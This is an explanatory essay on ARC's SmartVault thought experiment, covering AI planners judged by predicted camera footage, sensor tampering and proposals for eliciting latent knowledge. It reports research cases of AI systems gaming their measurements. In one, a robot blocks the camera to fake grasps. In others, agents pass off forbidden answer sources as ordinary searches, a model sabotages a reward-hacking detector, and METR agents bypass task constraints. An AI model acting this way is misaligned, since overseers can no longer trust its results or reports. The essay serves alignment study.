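# Judging AI plans by predicted camera footage when the cameras can be tampered with

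## The SmartVault: choosing plans by what a camera is predicted to show

An AI system can choose what to do by predicting the result of each candidate plan and carrying out the one whose prediction looks best. If the prediction is a video of what a camera would show, a person can watch it and approve or reject the plan without understanding how the plan works. But a plan can tamper with the camera so that it shows the result the person wants, whatever has happened. The predicted video can then be identical to that of a plan that achieves the result, so the person may approve either one.

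The standard statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, meaning how to get AI systems to act as people intend. The report centres on an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe it as a caricature, simple enough to reason about, of a difficulty they expect as machine-learning models take on more important decisions.

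Well before the SmartVault, Ring and Orseau studied agents that control their own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), they gave idealised agents a "delusion box", a device for rewriting observations before they arrive. They argued that agents seeking reward, a fixed goal or accurate prediction would all use the box, but that an agent seeking knowledge of its environment would avoid relying on it, because rewritten observations contain no information about the outside world. In the SmartVault, the corrupted observations reach a person, who has to make a decision based on them.

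### How the system chooses a plan

The SmartVault is a building with a diamond inside. It has many sensors and actuators (motors, locks and other devices that a machine uses to act on its surroundings), and the right combination of these can stop even a sophisticated robber. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators effectively, so they train an AI system to do it.

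The core of the system is the predictor, a learned model. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes them. The predictor is trained to predict this footage accurately, so the diamond affects its training only through what the camera shows.

The next part is the judge, a person who watches predicted footage and rates it. No one could watch the predicted footage for every possible plan, so the owner also trains a model to imitate the person's ratings, and "judge" can refer to either. The last part is the planner, a search procedure that looks for action sequences whose predicted footage the judge rates well. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search that chooses the whole sequence in advance. A practical system would use learned shortcuts and alternate between acting and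 observing, but they don't think either complication changes the basic picture. This kind of design is called model-based reinforcement learning.

It helps to write the procedure down. Let $o$ be the footage so far, $a$ a candidate action sequence and $o'$ the footage that follows. The predictor supplies a probability distribution $P(o' \mid o, a)$, the judge supplies a rating $R(o')$, and the planner picks

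$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{o' \sim P(o' \mid o, a)}\,[R(o')].$$

This expression does not include the world state, which here means whether the diamond is really in the vault. The world state can affect the choice of plan only through the footage.

Why have people rate footage at all, when they could rate the plans? A few action sequences are simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish. Many of the others involve so many interacting devices that no one could work out their joint effect by reading through them, and an owner who insisted on understanding every plan would have to give these up. Outcomes are easier. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines the vault developing traps that nobody designed, until one day a thief reaches the diamond and just seems to vanish. A viewer can't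 explain what happened but can see that the diamond is still there. (Alexander's vault learns from rewards after simulated robberies, while ARC's compares forecasts before it acts. Both depend on someone's rating of a picture.)

### When the footage and the vault disagree

The trouble shows up when one sets the possible outcomes side by side.

| Outcome | Predicted footage | World state | Judge's verdict |
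|---|---|---|---|
| The defence works | Diamond on its pedestal | Diamond on its pedestal | Good |
| Visible theft | Empty pedestal | Diamond gone | Bad |
| Replacement by a fake | What looks like the diamond on its pedestal | Diamond gone, imitation in its place | Good |
| Interference with the camera | Diamond on its pedestal | Diamond gone, camera showing a false picture | Good |

The judge rejects only the visible theft. With the fake, the camera works and transmits an accurate image of a worthless object. Both the fake and the hacked camera count as "sensor tampering", which is any action after which a sensor's reading stops tracking the world state it ought to show. Alexander's thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. A robber in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the write-up of a contest it held in early 2022, puts up a screen that plays a movie of the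 room with the diamond in it. If the screen goes up between two camera frames, a person watching the video won't see any change.

The planner ranks plans only by expected rating, so it can choose a bad plan without any ill will. Suppose the diamond would be visible in 90% of forecasts under an honest defence and in 99% with a screen in front of the camera. The planner will then choose the screen. Alexander makes the related point that a vault that could easily stop the thief might still get better ratings by helping. Extra cameras would make such plans harder to find, but the judge would still be rating sensor readings.

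*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turned the example into short computer programs, which makes the difference between measurement and reality exact. The vault is a list of items. One piece of code belongs to a protector and another to a robber, and the diamond counts as safe if and only if a diamond object remains in the list after both have run. Three measurements replace the camera: the greatest shine of any item, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector changes the vault's code so that the other two measurements are positive as well. Making several measurements falsely indicate a good outcome is called measurement tampering.

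### What the predictor has worked out

Suppose the planner finds a sequence of actions that ends with a screen in front of the camera, and ten minutes later a guard walks into the room. A working camera would show the guard, but the blocked one still shows the diamond in an otherwise empty room. To predict such footage reliably, the predictor must register somewhere in its computation that the camera no longer shows the room. This is the intuition behind ARC's claim that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages. It first figures out what is going on, then extracts a video from that. The information it uses for the forecast but leaves out of the video is its latent knowledge, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report that information honestly.

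The intuition is good, but it doesn't hold for every predictor. If footage of the vault nearly always shows a diamond, then "there will be a diamond in the picture" is a safe forecast for almost any plan. A crude predictor could get the tampered footage right without representing the screen at all, so it would have no knowledge of the screen to elicit. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge, but they offer informal criteria that exclude the crude predictor. Some feature of the model's computation has to track the fact in question robustly, and that feature has to improve the model's performance on the particular case at issue as well as in general. The SmartVault story assumes that its predictor meets these criteria, but whether a real one does would have to be checked.

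Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a variable is latent, or hidden, relative to some party, and that the relevant party here is the one asking the questions. In their example, a drone streams its camera picture and its LiDAR data (distance measurements made with a laser) to a human operator. The operator receives everything the drone's AI receives, but can't read the sizes and shapes of objects from the laser data. The SmartVault's judge may be in a similar position. The owner can give the judge the past footage and action sequence that the predictor works from, but the judge can't see what they imply.

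ARC chose the diamond because questions about it have plain answers. "Is the diamond in the room?" is a question about an ordinary object, and answering it takes no theory of what the AI is trying to do or of what it would mean for an AI to lie. ARC sets borderline cases aside. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is clearly robbery, but people could argue about whether it is robbery to replace the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. ARC calls the problem limited to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers the "narrow" version of ELK.

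Even a narrow answer would be very useful to the judge, who could reject the plan on learning that the diamond is not in the room, without knowing how the tampering worked. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough even for very powerful systems, because an AI that keeps people safe gives them time to settle the harder questions themselves. The vault example can't establish that much larger claim, and doesn't depend on it.

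### Reporters, and how ARC tests proposals for training them

ARC adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. The desired reporter is the direct translator, which answers from the predictor's model of the world. Suppose the predictor records what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond's position in the record and gives the description that fits. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, named this mapping from an AI's model of the world to a human's as the core difficulty.

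The reporter to worry about is the human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the actions. Suppose two futures have identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one and a hacked camera hides its theft in the other. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes for both futures, while the direct translator answers no for the one with the theft. The two reporters agree on cases that people fully understand, so training on those cases can produce a human simulator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under varying strengths of oversight, still uses both terms, which it takes from ARC.

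ARC has tested most proposals for getting a direct translator by playing a game on paper between a "builder" and a "breaker". Christiano's earlier post *My research methodology* describes essentially the same method. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker responds with a test case, a concrete story about how the predictor and the human might each represent the world. The builder says which reporter the training ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad one that it might produce instead. The builder can still argue that the story is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If that argument fails, the builder needs a new proposal. In the opening round, the builder suggests training on questions that people can answer with confidence, and the breaker replies that this might produce the human simulator.

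A successful counterexample has to show a model giving a clearly false answer to a question it understands, when it has the information to answer correctly. The counterexample doesn't have to be likely. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the 2022 contest, calls the problem unsolved "in the worst case" and grants that the situations it describes may never come up in practice. ARC sets such a strict standard because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, and there might be little time to find another.

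Working on paper is fast because a researcher can examine many training strategies in the time it would take to implement one. But ARC's counterexamples are best read as showing only that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work. The strategy might still work on every predictor anyone ever builds, and experiments are needed to learn how often it would fail. A researcher who insists on ruling out every conceivable failure may end up with overcomplicated designs that prevent failures that would never occur.

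At the time of the report, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. The contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered each of the main families of proposals with a counterexample. ARC's own work has since changed form. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a programme that uses the structure of a trained model to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically, even if it has never been seen to do so in testing.

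## The case for judging predicted video, and what the video cannot show

### Why watch outcomes at all

The advantage of rating outcomes instead of plans grows as AI systems improve, because their plans get harder to follow while the results people want stay much the same. Christiano and colleagues consider the alternative of not building systems that choose plans nobody understands. They worry that such systems may work very well, in which case somebody will deploy them even at significant risk.

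Rating a forecast also lets people judge an action before the robot takes it. A robot that learns by trial and error has to break something before anyone can label that as a mistake. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which people judge hypothetical behaviour, so the robot doesn't have to make the mistake first. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied the method in three-dimensional environments and discussed its requirements. The predictor needs enough recordings of safe exploration to learn from, and people have to be able to recognise an unsafe state when they see one. Sensor tampering makes unsafe states harder to recognise.

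The judge doesn't need access to the predictor's internals. A method that relies on reading a model's internal computation depends on how well someone understands that computation, whereas anybody can watch a video. The owner can also replace the predictor with a better one and keep the same judge.

### Robots judged on generated video

Robotics researchers already judge behaviour this way, mostly to compare policies, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Testing policies on hardware is slow, and some tests are too dangerous to run. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. Given a starting image and a series of robot poses, the model generates video of what the robot's cameras would show next.

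The team first tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. For each combination, the video model received the first frame from four cameras, and the policy then acted inside the generated video for eight seconds. People watched each clip and marked it as a success or a failure. Across the whole study, the team checked its predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The success rates in the generated videos ranked the eight versions accurately but were lower than the real rates.

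Next the team edited the starting images to include things that were new to the policies, such as a cloth behind the objects, a soft toy on the table or an unfamiliar object to pick up. It then recreated the edited scenes in the real world to test the predictions. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates across four kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86, which is a rough figure because it rests on only four data points. The ranking error was 0.06, where 0 is perfect. This measure, the mean maximum rank violation, finds the largest gap in real success rate between each kind of change and any other that the predictions ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages those gaps.

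The study's safety tests are the best argument for judging plans by their predicted outcomes. In one generated video, the robot is told "Quick, grab the red block!" and drives its gripper into a person's hand. In another, it closes a laptop with scissors still inside. The team repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. A viewer can reject either clip without knowing anything about the policy, and generating the video puts nobody's hand at risk.

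Newer studies report even closer agreement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluated six policies on the same 90 sessions, with OpenAI's GPT-5 judging the generated videos in place of a person. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, with a ranking error of 0.002. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a learned simulator closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies using 100 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) cautions that predicted success rates don't always match real ones, but considers them useful for ranking.

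Some researchers also use predicted video to choose actions, which is closer to what the SmartVault does. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026), a policy proposes several action sequences and a video model generates a clip of each. A model that interprets images and text picks the best clip, and the robot carries out that sequence. This system has the same parts as the SmartVault (predictor, planner and judge), though it compares only a few action sequences. Each candidate needs its own forecast, and the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that this limits how many a robot can compare in the time it has to act.

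These results are good evidence that video models can forecast ordinary robot behaviour well enough to rank policies. They are much weaker evidence about plans that a search has chosen because their predicted footage looks good, since the policies in the evaluation studies had learned to do tasks and nobody had selected them for looking successful on camera. Another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that agreement with real-world rankings depends on which policies researchers test. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a controller that exploits a flaw in the video model.

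### Same footage, same rating

Even a flawless video model would leave a gap. Let $s$ be everything that happens in the vault, and let $O(s)$ be the footage that the camera records of it. A judge who sees only the footage gives the rating $R(O(s))$. So for any two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$O(s_1) = O(s_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; R(O(s_1)) = R(O(s_2)),$$

whatever the rating function $R$ may be. A more accurate predictor doesn't help, because the camera really will record the same footage in both cases. A more attentive judge doesn't help either if the footage is identical. In practice it often won't be quite identical, since a looped recording might have shadows in the wrong place, for example. How far the limit reaches then depends on which differences the judge can notice.

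Forecasting error is a separate problem from camera tampering, although a planner can exploit it too. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran a standard search procedure on a navigation task, using a learned model to predict where each plan would end up. After 11 rounds of search 56% of the plans worked, but after 30 rounds only 39% did, even though the model's predicted outcomes kept improving. Scores computed from the model's own predictions were little better than chance at picking out the plans that had gone bad. Convincing video can also be wrong. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing video models sometimes show a robot completing a grasp that it actually missed. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, found that video quality didn't identify good decisions, but a check based on the model's error and its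 coverage of the relevant actions did. In all these cases the forecast is wrong, and carrying out the plan exposes the mistake. But when a plan tampers with the camera, the forecast is right, so the predicted footage will match the real footage when the owner compares them afterwards.

An invented example shows the harm this gap can do. Suppose the planner can either guard the door or play old footage of the vault on a loop. The judge rates footage 1 if it shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't, and the predictor predicts exactly what footage each plan would produce.

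| Plan (invented figures) | Probability that the diamond is safe | Probability that the footage shows a diamond | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the door | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Loop old footage | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The planner chooses the loop, which lowers the diamond's chance of being safe from 0.90 to 0.20. It would make the same choice if looping lowered that chance to zero.

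It might seem that a more suspicious judge would do better. Suppose the judge has heard about looped footage and now gives a picture of the diamond a rating of only 0.5. The expected ratings become 0.45 for guarding the door and 0.495 for the loop, so the loop still wins. More generally, let the judge give $b$ to footage with a diamond and $c$ to footage without one. A plan whose footage shows a diamond with probability $p$ then has an expected rating of

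$$c + (b - c)\,p,$$

which rises with $p$ whenever $b$ is greater than $c$. No amount of general distrust changes the ranking, as long as the judge still prefers a picture of a diamond to a picture of an empty pedestal. To rank the plans correctly, the judge has to treat the same picture differently depending on which plan produced it.

Allowing for tampered footage requires knowledge of the plans. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that a person who knows an AI assistant's policy and how the environment works can form well-calibrated beliefs about the world, even if the assistant interferes with what the person sees. An owner who knew that the plan was to loop old footage would ignore the video and put the chance that the diamond is safe at 0.20. But the owner is judging by video because they can't follow the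 plans.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training chatbots, relies on people who see only part of the world. In a simple form of RLHF, people compare pairs of behaviours and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The paper's setting is more general than chatbot training. A policy is any rule for choosing actions, so the vault's plans count as policies too.

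In this model, each history $s$ has a true value $G(s)$. The person sees only the observations, forms a belief about how likely each possible history is, and assigns $s$ an apparent value $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, which is the average true value under that belief. A policy $\pi$ has a true value $J(\pi)$ and an apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, which are the averages of $G$ and $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the histories it produces. If a given history always produces the same observations, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest apparent value.

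The person can be wrong in either direction, so there are two errors to keep track of:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

$E^+$ is how much the person overestimates the history and $E^-$ is how much they underestimate it. A bar over either one denotes its average under a policy. Lang and colleagues then define two faults, each relative to some reference policy:

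- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ than the reference policy and also a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and people overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ than the reference policy and also a lower $J$. People underestimate it less, but it achieves less.

Overjustification leaves people better informed by correcting an underestimate, but it sacrifices something more useful to do so. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole of a one-hour weekly meeting going through it in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In the vault, suppose (again with invented numbers) that locking the diamond in a steel box out of the camera's view would keep it safe with probability 0.97. The footage would show an empty pedestal, so the judge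 would give that plan 0. Guarding the door with the diamond on display gets 0.90, so the planner would choose it if those were the only two options. Judging by footage can therefore reject good plans as well as accept bad ones.

The main theorem covers cases where RLHF and the true values disagree about which policy is best. Suppose the policy that RLHF favours isn't truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy isn't one that RLHF would favour. Then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one. This follows from how the two errors are defined, since for any policy

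$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

The favoured policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal policy, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher $\bar{E}^+$, a lower $\bar{E}^-$, or both. A higher $\bar{E}^+$ with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $\bar{E}^-$ with a lower $J$ is overjustification.

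Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can rank first only if the extra error in its favour is at least as large as the difference in true value between it and the better policy. In the two-plan example, suppose the footage shows the diamond whenever the diamond is safe. The estimate for guarding the door then has no error, while the estimate for looping is 0.79 too high. Looping's true value is 0.70 lower, so it wins by 0.09.

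The theorem holds no matter what the person believes when they see each observation. But it does little more than classify the ways a rating can go wrong, and doesn't show how often they happen or how serious they are.

Suspicion does help in some cases. In one example in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an assistant installs two pieces of software and a person reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second piece, the person may think that the assistant never tried to install it, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. When the person considers hiding unlikely, silence looks better than an honest error message, so the assistant learns to discard its errors. If the person is suspicious enough, the assistant no longer benefits from doing this, and in simulations its behaviour changed exactly where Lang and colleagues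 had calculated it would. Suspicion works here because an honest attempt at installation always leaves a message, so the person can distrust silence without penalising honesty. Someone judging the vault footage can't do the same, because the honest plan and the loop both produce a picture of a diamond.

Another possible fix is to work out what the person believes on seeing each observation and correct for it. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values (up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy), but that in other cases even unlimited feedback isn't enough. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the person's feedback can reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values. The system could assign an absurdly high value to success with errors suppressed and still match every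 comparison the person makes. In four small experiments, the correction led to the best policy three times, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the correction more realistic. Nobody forms beliefs about the complete history of an environment, so they model beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether a robot is holding a ball. A person's approval then counts in favour of what they believe happened, even if something else happened. The remaining ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs across all the observations are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur.

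For the SmartVault, this approach could reveal that the owner wants the diamond kept safe, even from ratings of looped footage. The system would still need to know which plans keep the diamond safe, and the footage can't show that.

Emmons and colleagues found that even an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants sometimes does best by interfering with what the person sees. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects and left the person better informed. The assistant's choice of what to hide can convey something that only it knows, or the person's reaction can reveal their preferences. The assistant may also hide details from someone who makes more mistakes when given all of them. Interference is therefore not always a sign of bad intentions, and a rule against ever blocking a camera would sometimes make a well-meaning assistant less helpful,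 though probably not by much in a vault.

### Agents that have fooled their measurements

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects using feedback from people who watched video of it. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The camera worked normally throughout. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. That fix required somebody to notice the trick and find a cue that made real and apparent grasps look different. The people were rating behaviour that had already happened, but an accurate prediction of the same video would have misled them too.

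Language-model agents are usually judged by a test or a score instead of camera footage. Li and colleagues trained three small language models to answer questions by searching for information, and rewarded only task success. The models also had access to a forbidden source that contained the correct answers. All three used it less than 1% of the time before training and at least 99.7% of the time afterwards. The share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from between 16% and 33% to zero. In 5% to 15% of cases, the trained models also passed the forbidden material off as the result of an ordinary search. The experiment shows how thoroughly training can exploit a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often shortcuts exist, because the researchers planted this one.

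Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano used the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 to warn of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His reason was that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of actually helping, and they are learning to game the grading.

A model can also weaken the measuring instrument. Li and colleagues cite a case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a production language model was asked to build a detector for reward hacking, which means exploiting a task's scoring in unintended ways. The model wrote a credible-looking prompt for the detector and deliberately designed it to miss subtle exploits.

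In October 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a dataset of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research problems. In 103 of them, a model tried to bypass or ignore a task's constraints without any prompting. One agent, asked to make a fine-tuning script run faster, skipped the training and linked the reference model in place of the trained one, noting that this guaranteed a minimal difference between the two. This is the software version of replacing the diamond with a fake, because the comparison was accurate but made on the wrong model. Another agent was told not to train on hand-written answers, but wrote some itself and used them.

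METR warns against using the 103 runs to estimate how common such behaviour is, because its staff found them by looking for anomalous scores and suspicious keywords. The staff could confirm what had happened because they had complete transcripts of the agents' work. Someone with only the results of the fine-tuning task would have seen a fast script and a model that matched the reference.

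## More cameras, hidden sensors and follow-up experiments

Like METR's staff with their transcripts, the SmartVault's owner could try to see more than the camera's footage $O(s)$. If a second instrument gives readings $O'(s)$, the judge can rate the pair $(O(s), O'(s))$ and will confuse two histories only if they match on both instruments. Extra instruments can therefore shrink the set of histories that look alike, but never enlarge it. People disagree about how much this helps when a planner is searching for plans whose readings look good.

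The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded prizes to David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell for early proposals. Paul Christiano responded to their ideas in ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. He doubted that anyone had expected them to survive every counterexample.

### Several cameras and a shared weakness

The obvious first step, which Christiano and colleagues mention in their report, is to install many cameras that watch each other. Suppose a plan has a 0.1 chance of fooling any one camera, and fooling one makes it no easier to fool the next. Its chance of fooling three is then

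$$0.1^3 = 0.001.$$

Now suppose the cameras also share a weakness that lets a plan fool all three at once with probability 0.02. If the plan can still beat them separately when that fails, the total is

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 = 0.02098,$$

or about 0.021, which is 21 times the independent figure. Seven more cameras with the same weakness would hardly change this. They would cut the chance of beating every camera separately to one in ten billion, but the total would still be 0.02.

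Cameras can share weaknesses for ordinary reasons. In the comments on John Wentworth's *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, one reader imagines two identical cameras side by side on the ceiling. A screen some distance below them hides the room from both, even if whoever put it there meant to fool only one. A good counterfeit diamond looks real on every camera in the building. The recordings may also all end up on one computer, where a single intrusion can replace them all.

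The figure of 0.021 is the probability that a single plan, chosen without regard to the cameras, fools all three, but a planner compares many plans. If 200 candidate plans each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would fool all three cameras would be about 0.99, compared with 0.18 without the shared weakness.

The planner also ranks its candidate plans by their predicted footage. If a plan fools only one of three cameras, the pictures disagree and the judge will reject it. A plan that exploits the shared weakness produces three matching pictures of a diamond and, like looping old footage, can outscore an honest defence, so ranking the forecasts is enough to lead the planner to it. Another of Wentworth's readers notes that extra cameras can change which trick is easiest. Covering the lens may be enough to fool one camera, but the easiest way to fool a whole grid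 may be to make a counterfeit diamond.

Adding instruments that work on different principles, such as a scale under the pedestal, would be better than adding more cameras. A person who visits the vault, which Christiano and colleagues count as an important kind of sensor, is especially useful because they can walk behind a screen or pick up the diamond and test it. But the judge receives the visitor's report as one more reading, and if the predictor forecasts that report, the planner can search for plans that lead to a favourable report. In the worst case Christiano and colleagues consider, the SmartVault incapacitates the visitor, probably with help from other AI systems, and writes the report itself. A less drastic plan could use a fake diamond good enough to pass the visitor's tests.

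### Sensors held out of training

Perhaps the owner could install extra cameras, microphones or seismographs, keep them secret, and never ask the predictor to forecast their readings. People would check these readings before answering the questions that train the reporter, so they would sometimes catch tampering that the main camera missed. A reporter that imitates a person watching only the main camera would get those cases wrong, and training should penalise it.

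Christiano replied that training might instead produce a better human simulator. Let $A$ be the actions, $S_1$ the main camera's readings and $S_2$ the hidden sensor's readings. Let $H_2(A, S_1, S_2)$ be what a person would conclude from all of them, and let $P(A, S_1)$ be a forecast of the hidden readings. The bad reporter is then

$$H_1'(A, S_1) = H_2\big(A, S_1, P(A, S_1)\big).$$

The AI predicts what the hidden sensor will probably show, then answers as a person who had seen it would. This fits the new training data, and it gives the planner a reason to fool the hidden sensor as well. Christiano thinks the extra prediction might add little computation. The AI might notice the sensors, or guess where they are from what it has learned about the owner's past actions. It doesn't have to be right about which sensors exist, because when in doubt it can predict what a sensor would show and assume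 the person will see it.

Maxwell's first reply was that the operators control what data the AI gets, and that if they don't, they have already lost. They can train the SmartVault only on data from before they installed the new sensors, and leave out information about their own past actions. A policy learned from that data would be unlikely to account for those particular sensors. The reply seems reasonable for one microphone in one vault. It is less convincing for a predictor that keeps learning after the installation, and a reporter could still assume that people probably have a microphone somewhere.

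His second reply accepts that $H_1'$ could arise and tries to remove its effect on the planner. The operators first train a function $F_2(A, S_1, S_2)$ to say where the diamond is. They build the training set so that the function can score perfectly only by relying on the second sensor. In many examples the second sensor's readings aren't what the actions and the main camera would lead anyone to expect, and the correct answer follows the second sensor. The operators then define

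$$F_1(A, S_1) = F_2(A, S_1, \bar{s}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a fixed recording in which nothing interesting happens. They use $F_1$ to rate plans. Whatever a plan would do to the real second sensor, the rating function receives the same dull recording, so the planner gains nothing by fooling that sensor. Maxwell admitted that the idea was half-baked and might have unintended consequences. His broader point was that there is plenty of room for invention if researchers think about learning functions from datasets and stop imagining the AI as a person.

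This construction has a drawback. If $F_2$ has learned to follow the second sensor whatever the main camera shows, then $F_2(A, S_1, \bar{s})$ is the same for every plan, and the planner has no reason to protect the diamond. If the second sensor instead settles only part of the question, such as whether anyone has entered the corridor, the rating depends on the main camera for everything else, and the planner again has a reason to fool that camera. The second sensor is still useful as an independent check, since nothing rewards the planner for corrupting it, but the rating is no more reliable than before. Better labels aren't guaranteed to fix this either, since Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect.

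Wentworth makes more direct use of an independent check. He lets the predictor learn about every sensor and keeps some of them out of the planner's scoring. The planner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{main readings after the plan}) \mid \text{actions, main readings so far}\big],$$

in which the held-out readings don't appear. Before carrying out the plan, the owner compares the forecast for the main sensors with the forecast for the held-out ones. A plan that fakes only the main readings scores as well as a plan that fakes everything. If faking the rest would use up resources that could make the main picture more reliable, the planner will leave the held-out sensors alone, and the forecasts will disagree.

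Held-out sensors are useful against a planner, but a tampering plan can still fool them by accident, as the screen below the two ceiling cameras does. A thief who wants to fool the owner also has a reason to cover every sensor. Wentworth suggests that a thief who doesn't know the diamond well might be exposed by a tiny flaw in the real stone that is visible in earlier footage but missing from the picture on the thief's screen. He has no answer for a thief who can copy the readings from the real diamond. He suspects that the problem may have no solution even in principle if the thief can run the owner's whole prediction system, because the thief can then look up the forecast and do something else.

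One reader objected that the owner can use the check only once, and Wentworth agreed. Suppose (with invented numbers) that of every 100 top-rated plans, 90 fool only the main sensors, 9 fool everything and 1 protects the diamond. The first mismatch is a valuable warning. But if the owner keeps replacing mismatched plans until one passes, that plan has a 90% chance of fooling everything. Another reader thought "once" was too strict, since the evidence weakens gradually with each retry. That is fair, but each failure also suggests that the top-rated plans tend to involve tampering, so a later pass deserves less trust than a pass on the first try.

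### Forecasts for sensors nobody installed

Operators can buy only a limited number of cameras, but a trained model can perhaps predict what any number of hypothetical cameras would show. To train one, they install sensors at random, record the readings, and teach the model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. Christiano calls this model Predict+. The judge can then use it to predict what a camera behind the pedestal would have shown, even though there is no camera there.

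Maxwell's version begins with six numbers for a sensor's position and orientation, adds its type (visual, auditory or touch), and eventually replaces the type with a description in ordinary language. This could describe a sensor that nobody knows how to build. He also suggests having an AI search for "pivotal" sensors, whose readings would change the person's verdict on a plan. That is a good use of search, because one optimiser looks for evidence against the plans that another has found.

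Christiano's first objection is that every sensor in Predict+'s training data really existed. A model that can work out that no camera stands behind the pedestal may instead predict what the dataset would contain if someone had entered a description of a nonexistent camera. Such an entry would be a sign that something odd is going on. He thinks this could well be the most natural behaviour for a predictor that models the world well, because the intended answer requires reasoning about a situation it has already ruled out. Forcing the model to assume that the camera exists might produce even stranger predictions.

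Maxwell answered that this failure would at least be easy to spot, so a model that returns static for a missing camera is less dangerous than a human simulator, whose answers look fine. He also proposed ways to remove the failure through training. In one, the operators pan a camera around an empty vault and record the view. They then fix an audio sensor to the wall, pan again, and train the model to predict the audio from the earlier panorama, in which no audio sensor is visible. A model does best on this task if it predicts what the absent sensor would have recorded had it been installed and working normally.

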